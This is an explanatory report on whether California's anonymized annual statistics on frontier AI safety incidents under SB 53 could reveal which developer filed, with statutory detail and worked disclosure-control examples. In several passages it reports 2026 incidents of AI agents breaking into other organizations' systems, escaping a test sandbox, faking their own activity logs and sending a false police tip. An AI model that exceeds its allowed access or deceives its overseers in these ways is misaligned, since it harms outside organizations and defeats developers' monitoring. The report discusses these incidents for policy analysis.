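# Re-identification risk in anonymized statistics about frontier AI developers

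## What must California report, and about how many developers?

Re-identification means working out which person or organization a piece of anonymized information describes. Statistical agencies have long guarded against it in censuses and business surveys, where a rare trait or one dominant firm can reveal a respondent's identity. California will face the same problem from 2027, when it must start reporting each year, without naming companies, on serious safety incidents at the developers of the most advanced AI models. Few companies build such models, and anyone who follows the industry can list most of them.

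California's reporting duty comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which then produces an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about those incidents.

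### Who must report

SB 53 sorts developers by two tests, one of which is computing power. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun training one and intends to use that much computing power.

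The other test is revenue. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk and regularly send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of the risk from using their own models internally.

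Every frontier developer must report incidents, regardless of revenue. The California State Assembly's legislative background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the whole law as applying to developers above both the computing and revenue thresholds, which is too narrow for incident reporting. However, only large frontier developers, which are above both thresholds, face the civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident.

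Legislators deliberately kept the group small. According to a September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the computing threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation who the law covers. The state's Department of Technology instead makes yearly recommendations to the Legislature.

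### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer has to report only a "critical safety incident", and SB 53 recognizes four kinds.

| Event | Harm or risk that makes it reportable |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes to pass | Harm from that risk, which by definition involves more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
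| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior | No injury needed, but the behavior must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

Weights are the numerical parameters a model acquires in training; someone who steals them can run the model without its developer. A "catastrophic risk" is defined by its kind as well as its scale. It must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

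These conditions are demanding. The theft of a leading model's weights would not be reportable by itself if nobody was physically harmed. Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that can qualify when nobody is hurt and nothing is destroyed, so it is probably the most likely source of reports in an ordinary year. The Assembly's background paper omits deception and mentions only death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion.

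A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be a police force or public safety agency instead of Cal OES. Developers may amend a report when they learn more. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, them to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

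Each filing, meaning one incident report submitted to a government body, contains four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

Three of these are easy to tabulate: the date as a month or quarter, the reasons as a category, and internal use as a yes or no. The developer's name is not on the statutory list, though Cal OES will ordinarily know who filed. The filings are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a member of the public cannot demand a copy, but Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

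### The two annual reports

Cal OES's report goes to the Legislature and the Governor and covers incidents that the office has reviewed "since the preceding report". Its total may differ from the number of developer filings because members of the public can file through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' submissions and may review the public's, so the total can include an event that no developer reported. Because the report covers incidents by date of review, an incident that a developer reports in December may not appear until the following year's report.

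Cal OES may designate a federal reporting standard as equivalent to California's, even if that standard doesn't require developers to send California anything. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard then satisfies SB 53, so its incidents could be missing from the state's figures.

SB 53 does not define "anonymized", but it bars Cal OES from including information in its reports that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, or that other laws prohibit.

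The second report comes from the Attorney General and also begins on January 1, 2027. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, it covers disclosures by "covered employees", also in anonymized and aggregated form. A covered employee is someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 protects them when they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Attorney General must also leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. The rules for Cal OES's report have no similar clause to protect employees' confidentiality or developers' identities.

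### No public count so far

Cal OES has not published its first report. The state's register of agency reports gives a due date of January 1, 2027 and lists no report (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Cal OES has not published a running count of filings either.

*Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), CalMatters' transcript of an August 10, 2026 hearing, shows that the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked whether the SB 53 portal had received any reports. The previous month, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, gave no number. He replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents and that OpenAI's "did not meet the threshold".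 Snow had already told the committee that the state knew of that summer's incidents from voluntary public disclosure, and that Cal OES had since briefed developers on their obligations. Bauer-Kahan said it was "[u]nclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

Snow did not explain which part of the definition the breach failed to meet. The breach apparently injured nobody, which would rule out the categories that require physical harm, and no witness suggested damage near $1 billion. The deception category is harder to rule out. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, later reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. It cited an investigation that the research nonprofit METR published in late August, after Snow testified. The exception for evaluations applies only to tests designed to elicit deception, and a hacking test is not obviously such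 a test. But the deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 includes no method for measuring that. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to give a legal classification while the company's investigation continued. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover every cyber incident at an AI company.

On this evidence, the first report could well contain a total between zero and five. That may change, because on December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen the law. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would make loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer reportable, generally within 24 hours. It would also define large frontier developers as those that spend more than $100 million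 a year on frontier AI research and development.

### How many developers?

SB 53 does not create a public register of frontier developers, so outsiders have to infer how many there are from the safety frameworks that companies publish and from estimates of how much computing power their models used.

Frameworks show which companies regard themselves as covered. Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), and it wrote of "frontier AI developers like ourselves" in its own notice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Some of these may not be covered, because companies began publishing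 such policies voluntarily in 2023, two years before SB 53, and a company can have one without having trained a model above 10^26 operations. The Assembly's background paper names only four companies as makers of today's leading systems: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

The computing test determines who must report incidents, but it is hard to apply from outside because companies seldom disclose how much computing power a training run used. It is easier to tell whether the technology giants meet the revenue test. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in October that outside analysts believed only a few models exceeded the computing threshold. A projection cited on the legal news site JD Supra put the number at about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. One company may train several of these models, so the number of developers grows more slowly.

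Estimates of this kind now look less reliable. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Outsiders may also have overestimated other companies' computing power, and some of those companies may not be covered.

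Kaplan's statement does not exempt Anthropic from the law, because a single model above the threshold makes its maker a frontier developer, and "most" allows for one. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having exceeded it, though this is an inference, not a disclosure. The statement does affect the number of reportable incidents, since Anthropic need not report one that involves only a model below the threshold. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that one of the models in the company's security incidents was not a frontier model.

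Even the officials in charge have described the law's reach loosely. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that no company had met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed. If she meant the computing-power threshold, her statement conflicts with the estimates Carnegie cited, but Mission Local took her to mean the harm thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still faces in implementing it. The Department of Technology must give the Legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a company is covered.

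California's reports would probably cover roughly four to twelve developers, most likely including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The number is probably closer to four if Kaplan's point about overestimates also applies to other companies.

### Cells and contributors

Suppose five developers, A, B, C, D and E, report 6, 2, 1, 0 and 0 incidents in a year, and Cal OES reviews them all and publishes the total, 9. Statisticians call each published number in a table a cell, so this total is a cell. Its contributors are the developers with at least one incident in the count, here A, B and C. If Cal OES splits the total by type of incident or by quarter, it creates more cells, most of which will have fewer contributors.

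Re-identification would occur if a reader worked out that one particular incident involved C. Attribute disclosure is broader, because it includes learning any fact about a known developer from the table, even if the reader cannot match any filing to a developer. For example, if the table showed zero incidents of stolen model weights, every reader would learn that Cal OES had reviewed no such incident at A or any of the other four developers.

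## How can a table of counts show which developer filed?

Suppose Cal OES publishes more than the total of 9 and also splits the year's incidents by type. Seven concern deceptive behavior by a model, two concern loss of control, and the other two categories are empty. Cal OES itself knows which developer filed what:

| | Deceptive behavior | Loss of control | Access to weights | Catastrophic harm | Total |
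|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Published** | **7** | **2** | **0** | **0** | **9** |

Only the bottom row is public. The 20 cells above it (five developers times four types) are hidden, so anyone who wants to know what a particular developer reported has to work them out from the published totals. Statisticians call this person an intruder, although the word does not imply a break-in. We assume for now that the intruder knows which five companies the law covers but has no other outside information, and that every incident came from a developer's own filing.

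### What a zero reveals

Two of the published totals are zero. A developer cannot have a negative number of incidents, so if the five developers' counts add up to zero, each count is zero. The intruder can therefore fill in 10 of the 20 hidden cells with certainty, two for each developer.

*Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues, 2009) traces attribute disclosure in tables to empty cells of this kind, including cells that become empty once an intruder subtracts what they already know. *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Tables of Counts* (Smith and Elliot, 2008) argues that an intruder can learn something about a target with certainty if, and only if, they can recover at least one zero. Without a zero, any combination of traits might still be the target's. In one of the paper's examples, a table counts benefit recipients by county and race, and all 30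 recipients in one county are Black. The table reveals the race of every recipient who lives there, even though nobody can tell the 30 records apart.

Zeros are more informative when the data cover every company. If a survey covers only a sample, readers may not know whether a given company took part, and *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, a primer for US federal agencies, treats that doubt as a form of protection. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report, so the zeros apply to all five. However, the table counts only incidents that Cal OES reviewed, so a zero for thefts doesn't rule out a theft that a developer illegally failed to report.

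Most companies would be glad for the public to know they had no thefts. But a zero could embarrass D if journalists already knew of an incident there that looked reportable, because the zero would mean that either D did not report the incident or Cal OES did not count it.

Totals above zero reveal much less. An outsider learns that no developer had more than seven deception incidents or more than two involving loss of control. There are 330 ways to divide seven incidents among five developers and 15 ways to divide two, so 4,950 possible hidden grids (330 × 15) fit the published row.

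### Subtracting one's own filings

A developer can narrow this down further than an outsider because it knows its own row. A subtracts its five deception incidents and its one loss-of-control incident from the totals, and finds that the other four developers had two and one between them. Only 40 grids still fit. The same arithmetic works for the other developers, and for any two that share their figures:

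| Who subtracts | Deception incidents left | Loss-of-control incidents left | Possible filers | Grids that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | 7 | 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 4,950 |
| D | 7 | 2 | A, B, C, E | 1,200 |
| B | 5 | 2 | A, C, D, E | 560 |
| C | 7 | 1 | A, B, D, E | 480 |
| A | 2 | 1 | B, C, D, E | 40 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | B, D, E | 6 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | C, D, E | 3 |

Developer A learns the most because it filed the most. D filed nothing but still learns more than an outsider, because it can rule itself out. No developer working alone can prove which other developers filed, though C gets close because it knows that exactly one other developer had exactly one loss-of-control incident.

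B can subtract its own two deception incidents from the total of seven and conclude that no other developer had more than five, which is A's exact number. If B already assumes that A had most of the incidents, its best guess will be right or nearly right. The US primer distinguishes frequency tables, which count respondents, from magnitude tables, which add up a quantity such as sales for each respondent. In a magnitude table, the largest contributor is usually the easiest to estimate. A table of incidents looks like a frequency table, but the parties to protect are the developers, and each can have several incidents. A cell of 7 therefore seems to cover many developers even though only two contribute to it and one of them accounts for five incidents. Statistical agencies have rules for withholding such cells.

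Two developers that share their figures can work out some of the others' counts with certainty. If A and B share theirs, they account for every deception incident, so they know that C, D and E had none. They also know that one of those three had a single loss-of-control incident, but not which one. That fills in 17 of the 20 hidden cells. A and C would also fill in 17, but a different set. They would know that B, D and E had no loss-of-control incidents and had two deception incidents between them, but not how those were divided.

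Statisticians have known about this weakness since at least 1972, when, according to Smith and Elliot, Fellegi pointed out that each member of a two-member group can learn about the other. They recount that a US Department of Commerce report extended the idea to coalitions in 1978, and add that an intruder who knows enough about some members of a group, from whatever source, can subtract them without their help. A developer that announces its own filings therefore lets any reader subtract those filings from the table's counts.

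In practice, subtraction under SB 53 would be less reliable. A may not know whether its December filing was counted in the total, or whether the total includes an incident that only a member of the public reported. Either could put the remainder off by one, which could lead A to the wrong conclusion when the remainder is only one.

### Splitting the count more finely

If Cal OES divided the incidents by type, quarter and internal use at once, it would have 32 cells (4 × 4 × 2) for nine incidents, and at least 23 of them would have to be empty. The result might look like this, leaving out the two empty types:

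| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, internal use | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Deception, other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Loss of control, internal use | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of control, other | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Five of the nine incidents are now alone in their cells. A count of 1 gives a fairly specific description of a single developer's incident, though it does not name the developer. Suppose the loss-of-control incident in the second quarter was C's. Anyone who already knew that C had lost control of a model that spring would learn that the incident did not involve internal use. From the yearly totals, C knew only that another developer had also lost control of a model at some point. It would now learn that this happened between July and September, during internal use.

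The same thing happens in population statistics. sdctools' *Frequency tables*, a handbook chapter on protecting tables of counts, describes 2001 UK census data for an area with 184 residents, including only one man aged 85 or over. Without protection, an additional table on health would have shown his neighbors that he was in poor health and had a limiting long-term illness.

Publishing several small tables instead of one large one does not necessarily help. Imagine that Cal OES published three: type by quarter, type by internal use, and quarter by internal use. A reader could rebuild the full table from them:

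1. The quarter-by-use table shows that all three third-quarter incidents involved internal use, so the loss-of-control incident in that quarter did too.
2. The type-by-use table shows only one loss-of-control incident with internal use, so the one in the second quarter must have been of the other kind.
3. Only one second-quarter incident did not involve internal use, so both deception incidents in that quarter did.
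4. Every incident in the first and fourth quarters concerned deception, so the reader can copy their internal-use figures straight across.

Smith and Elliot note that this can work even when none of the three smaller tables contains a zero.

Differencing can also be applied to successive versions of a table. If a developer amended a report and Cal OES then issued a corrected table with eight deception incidents instead of seven, the difference would isolate the added incident, along with its quarter and any other details in the table. A change in Cal OES's category boundaries could have the same effect. The sdctools chapter gives an example with two tables of working hours that are identical except that the first band is under 20 hours in one and under 25 in the other. Subtracting one from the other isolates a single man who works 20 to 24 hours.

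### Guessing who filed when there is one incident

An intruder who cannot be certain which developer filed can still estimate the odds. Suppose Cal OES reports exactly one incident in a quieter year and gives no details. Suppose also that incidents are independent (one does not make another more or less likely) and that the average yearly rates are 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.2 for C, and 0.1 each for D and E, for a total of 1.6.

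Under the usual model for such events, the Poisson distribution, a developer with rate *r* has no incidents in a year with probability *e*^(−*r*) and exactly one with probability *r* × *e*^(−*r*). For the year's only incident to be A's, A must have one and the other four must have none. The probability of that is:

0.8*e*^(−0.8) × *e*^(−0.4) × *e*^(−0.2) × *e*^(−0.1) × *e*^(−0.1) = 0.8*e*^(−1.6)

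For B the result is 0.4*e*^(−1.6), and the results for the other developers have the same form. The factor *e*^(−1.6) is the same for every developer and cancels out, so the chance that the incident came from a given developer is that developer's rate divided by the sum of the rates. This is 0.8/1.6, or 50%, for A, 25% for B, 12.5% for C, and 6.25% each for D and E. The probability of exactly one incident in a year is 1.6*e*^(−1.6), about 32%, so such a year would not be unusual.

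Developers can again estimate who filed more accurately than outsiders can. If A knows it did not file, it removes its own 0.8 from the sum and calculates the probability that B filed as 0.4/0.8, or 50%, twice the outsider's figure. If B knows it did not file, it calculates the probability that A filed as 0.8/1.2, or 67%.

These percentages depend heavily on the rates, which are not in the table. An intruder would have to guess them, perhaps from how many models each company runs or how many problems it has had before. If all five rates were equal, each developer would have a 20% chance of having filed. If A's rate were 1.6 instead of 0.8, its chance would be 67%.

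A published count of one slightly lowers the chance that A filed anything, from 55% (1 − *e*^(−0.8)) to 50%, and lowers B's from 33% to 25%. The count still matters because it confirms that an incident occurred, and people will want to know whose it was.

A large count has the opposite effect. With nine incidents and the same relative rates, each incident still has a 50% chance of being A's, but the chance that none of them is A's is 0.5^9, or 0.2%. There is a 92% chance that B had at least one incident and a 70% chance that C did. A large total therefore doesn't show who was behind any one incident, but it makes it nearly certain that the most incident-prone developer was behind at least one. These figures are rough, because nine incidents in a year when 1.6 were expected would suggest that the rates were wrong. Incidents may also not be independent, since one badly behaved model can cause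 several.

### k-anonymity and its limits

The best-known formal standard for anonymity comes from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. A Massachusetts agency had released medical records of about 135,000 state employees and their families, which it believed were anonymous. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and looked for William Weld, the state's governor. Six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. The medical records also included birth date, sex and ZIP code, so Sweeney could identify which were his.

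In *k-Anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) calls such a set of details a quasi-identifier. The details do not name anyone, but an intruder can match the combination to an outside source. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears at least *k* times, so an intruder who matches on those details cannot narrow the search to fewer than *k* records.

Suppose Cal OES published a list with one line for each incident, giving its quarter, type and internal-use answer. Five of the nine lines would be unique, so the list would not even be 2-anonymous. If Cal OES deleted the quarter and the internal-use answer, the list would have seven identical lines for deception and two for loss of control, which would make it 2-anonymous.

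This is weaker than it sounds, because Sweeney assumes that no two records belong to the same person, whereas A has six of the nine incidents. Even if A had filed all nine, the list of types would still be 2-anonymous. The obvious fix is to count developers instead of filings and require that at least *k* developers could have filed each filing. But *k* could then be at most five, because the group has only five developers.

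Even five possible filers give weak protection, partly because they are not equally likely. In the one-incident year, any of the five developers could have filed, but the chance that A did is 50%, not 20%. Ruling out a few members also changes the odds more in a small group. In a hospital with thousands of patients, ruling out one person hardly affects the odds for the others, but a developer that did not file can rule itself out of the five, and two that cooperate can narrow the list to three.

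An intruder can learn a target's sensitive value without picking out the target's record if every record in the group has the same value. Sweeney's example of a 2-anonymous table includes two Black women born in 1965 in the same broad ZIP area, both with hypertension, so anyone who knows that a woman of that description is in the table learns her diagnosis. In the fictional list, both first-quarter incidents concern deception. A reader who knows that B had an incident in that quarter therefore knows what kind it was, even if they cannot tell which line is B's.

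*The Hardness and Approximation Algorithms for L-Diversity* (2009) points out that a larger *k* does not remove this problem, because k-anonymity places no condition on the sensitive values. A stricter standard, l-diversity, requires each group to contain at least *l* "well-represented" sensitive values, according to *A-COMPASS* (2026), which treats it as a response to attacks that use uniform groups or background knowledge.

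The second quarter of the fictional list has two deception incidents and one loss-of-control incident, but C can still get around the protection that a mix of types provides. C knows that the loss-of-control incident is its own, so any other developer with an incident that quarter must have had a deception incident. The sdctools chapter calls this within-group disclosure.

Background knowledge can also take forms that l-diversity does not cover. *Worst-Case Background Knowledge for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (2007) gives the example of a married couple, Charlie and Hannah, who both go to the hospital. From the published data, a neighbor puts the chance that Charlie has the flu at 2/5. The neighbor also knows that Hannah recently had a flu shot and Charlie did not, which raises the estimate to 10/19, or 53%.

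K-anonymity protects against direct matching to known outside sources, but Sweeney acknowledges that other inferences may still reveal identities.

### Suspicion and proof

Most inferences from a small table fall short of proof. Reiter and Rubin's *Crowds*, which describes a system that hides who sent a web request by passing it among a group of users, ranks degrees of anonymity that are useful for describing these inferences. From most to least anonymous, a sender is "beyond suspicion" if they appear no more likely than anyone else in the group to have sent the message. With "probable innocence", the sender may be the leading suspect but appears no more likely to be responsible than not. With "possible innocence", there is a nontrivial chance that someone else sent the message. A sender is "provably exposed" if the attacker can prove their identity to others.

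Nobody can prove from the table who filed in the one-incident year. The public puts the chance that it was A at exactly 50%, the highest that still counts as probable innocence. B knows that it did not file, so it puts the chance at 67%, which leaves A with only possible innocence.

Reiter and Rubin think that probable innocence should deter many attackers from acting, because their suspicions are likely to be wrong. This is less reassuring for a developer, because a newspaper could accurately report that A was the most likely source of the state's only AI safety incident, and A would have trouble rebutting the report without saying whether it had filed.

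Statistical agencies often tolerate inferences of this kind. The US primer gives two reasons: statistics are meant to support inferences, and those inferences describe groups and are often poor predictors for individuals. The second reason is weaker here because the intruder starts with a separate estimate for each of five well-known companies. Elliot and colleagues' glossary uses the term probability-based disclosure when published data support a statement that is very likely but not certain to be correct. The 99.8% chance that A contributed to a total of nine would qualify. A 50% chance that A was behind a single incident probably would not, although it could harm A more.

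A company can also be suspected of an incident it didn't have. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, covers a similar case involving people rather than companies. If someone infers a homeowner's income from the price of their house, the inferred figure is the homeowner's personal data even if it is wrong. In the nine-incident year, A knows that another developer had a loss-of-control incident. If the relative rates above also hold for that type of incident, A will see a 50% chance that the developer was B and a 25% chance that it was C, and its leading suspect will be the wrong company.

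## What do news, company statements and other governments' figures add?

So far, the intruder has had only the published table, a list of five developers and, in some cases, their own filings. Real readers will also have newspapers, company blog posts and, from 2028, similar reports from other states. They could use these sources for linkage, which means matching an unnamed entry to facts known from elsewhere, as Sweeney did when she matched medical records to a voter list.

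### Matching an entry to the news

A match can be informative without being certain. In the year with exactly one incident, an outsider puts the chance that C filed at 12.5%. Suppose Cal OES gives the quarter of the incident, and newspapers reported a serious model failure at C that quarter but none at the other four developers. Suppose also that 60% of reportable incidents reach the press, and that a developer with nothing to report still has a 5% chance of such a story in any quarter. To compare C with A:

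- If C filed, its incident reached the press (60%) and A had no unrelated story (95%).
- If A filed, its incident stayed out of the press (40%) and C had an unrelated story (5%).

This news coverage is 28.5 times as likely if C filed (0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57) as if A, B, D or E filed (0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02). It therefore raises the chance that C filed from 12.5% to 80% [(0.125 × 28.5) / (0.125 × 28.5 + 0.875)]. Without the coverage, C was the third most likely filer.

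The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows how this could work with a real event. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents running on two of its models, one of them unreleased, during an internal test, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recount. Cal OES held that the breach was not reportable, so it should not appear in the first annual report. But suppose it had been reportable, and Cal OES published one line per incident based on the items in each filing:

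| Item | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Month | July 2026 |
| Reason it qualifies | Deceptive techniques against the developer |
| Internal use | Yes |
| Description | AI agents under test gained access to another company's systems |

The month rules out some incidents but does not single out the Hugging Face breach. It excludes, for example, an incident in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, according to a Reuters report cited by Mission Local. But KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI disclosed on July 20 that a different unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model also sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police that month.

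The internal-use flag would exclude failures that happened only while customers were using the models. It might also exclude a case where Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. But it would not distinguish the Hugging Face breach from the other July incidents, which also happened during the developers' own testing.

The description narrows the candidates most, because neither the GitHub post nor the police tip involved breaking into another company. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models entered other organizations' systems, so a careful reader would check whether any of those break-ins happened in July. The stated reason would also point to OpenAI, because its agents faked activity logs, which fits the deception category. A few more words, such as "a platform for sharing AI models", would remove any doubt.

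Anyone who made this match would already know about the breach. But a filing must give the reasons an incident qualifies, so they would also learn that OpenAI had told the state that the breach demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". That could matter a great deal to OpenAI, because California's Attorney General is investigating the breach, according to Mission Local.

Entries like this may become real. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), and AB 1 would make similar loss-of-control incidents reportable.

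### Incidents the public already knows about

Anonymity matters least for incidents that cause many deaths or vast damage. An incident that killed more than 50 people would be in the news long before Cal OES published its annual report, and journalists, courts and legislators would be trying to find out whose model was involved. Arnold and Llerena criticize the state laws for this reason, arguing that the government and the public learn little new from the reports if developers report only massive harm.

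Smaller harms are harder to classify. SB 53 covers a loss of control that injures one person, and a local newspaper might report such an injury as an ordinary industrial accident, perhaps naming the company but not mentioning AI. If the state's annual report then listed a loss-of-control incident with one injury in the same month, a reader could connect the two and learn what caused the accident.

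Deceptive behavior seen only inside a company is at the other extreme. Nobody outside is hurt, so there is no victim to complain or accident to investigate, and the only witnesses are employees. An outsider has no news story to match with the entry and has to rely on guesses about which developer has the most incidents. Anonymity matters most to the developer in these cases, and the annual report is also most useful to the public, which may have no other way to learn of the incident.

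This protection weakens once a model affects someone outside the company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two cases in which disclosure was slower. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's three break-ins, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

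Delays like these also mean that an entry may become identifiable after publication. If Cal OES publishes a description in January and a newspaper first reports the event in March, readers can match the two then. Cal OES cannot withdraw what it has published, so it would have to judge each description by what might become public later as well as by what is public now.

### Elimination and silence

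Readers might also identify a developer from what its competitors say. The argument goes like this:

1. Readers know which developers the law covers.
2. The annual report shows that at least one of them had an incident.
3. A developer that filed nothing gains by saying so, because it escapes suspicion.
4. Readers believe such a denial, because a false one would be risky.
5. A developer that did file cannot honestly deny it, so it stays silent.
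6. The silent developers are therefore the ones that filed.

Each denial gives the next developer a stronger reason to issue its own, a process economists call unraveling. In the one-incident year, the public initially puts the chance that A filed at 50% and the chance that B did at 25%. If D and E deny filing, these chances rise to 57% and 29%. If C also denies filing, they rise to 67% and 33%. B then has more to gain from a denial than it did at the start, and if B denies filing too, only A could have filed.

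The first two premises are fairly safe, at least in a year with incidents. The fourth has some legal support. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both forbid a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Both exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that reported a critical safety incident and then publicly denied having had one would have trouble using that exemption.

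The third premise is much weaker, because a denial is legally risky too. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A denial could also be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A developer that says it had no reportable incidents takes a legal position on every borderline event of the year, and OpenAI's witness at the August hearing declined to take one on even a single event. A developer with three borderline events and no filings might prefer to say nothing rather than invite questions about them.

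A developer may also be wrong about its own record. Anthropic's model sent the false police tip in July, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September. The tip would not have been a critical safety incident, but it shows that a company can be unaware of a problem for two months. If a developer said on the day of the annual report that it had had no incidents, it might have to correct itself in the spring, which would attract more attention than saying nothing.

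The fifth premise fails if developers can be vague. "We have met all our reporting obligations" would be true of A, which filed six incidents, and of D, which filed none. Only a specific denial, such as "we filed no critical safety incident reports in 2027," is evidence that a developer filed none. Some developers also announce their own incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Readers can then match the announcement to the entry without interpreting anyone's silence.

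Events in 2026 suggest that a developer's silence is weak evidence that it has had no incidents. KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. It noted that the lack of similar disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI did not show that they had no such incidents. Meta and Google later acknowledged break-ins by their own models.

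How much a reader can infer from a developer's silence depends on what that developer usually does when it has nothing to report. Suppose B, D and E have denied filing in the one-incident year, and A and C have said nothing. Whichever of A and C did not file stayed silent despite having nothing to report. A reader can therefore compare the two possibilities by multiplying A's rate (0.8) by the chance that C would stay silent with nothing to report, and C's rate (0.2) by the chance that A would.

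| What readers know about A's and C's habits | Chance that A filed | Chance that C filed |
|---|---|---|
| Both deny equally often when innocent | 80% | 20% |
| A denies 90% of the time when innocent; C never comments | 98% | 2% |
| C denies 90% of the time when innocent; A never comments | 29% | 71% |

When A and C have the same habits of speaking, their silence adds no information to the other three denials. When their habits differ, silence makes the developer that usually speaks more suspect. This can make C the leading suspect even though A averages four times as many incidents.

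A developer can therefore protect itself in bad years by never commenting, but it then gives up the benefit of denying in good years. A developer that announces a clean record in 2027 and refuses to comment in 2028 comes close to admitting that it filed in 2028. Never commenting also does not protect a developer from other developers' denials, since four specific and truthful denials would identify the fifth developer.

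### What language models can match

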